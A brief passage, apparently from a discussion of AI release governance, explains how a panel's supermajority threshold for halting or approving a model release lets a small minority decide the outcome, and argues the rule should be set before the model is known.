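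The voting rule can favor one side. If a panel of 100 needs 80 votes to halt a release, a company can prevent the halt by winning over 21 members. If the release instead needs 80 votes to go ahead, 21 opponents can block it. Whoever writes the rule should therefore choose it before anyone knows which model the panel will consider.
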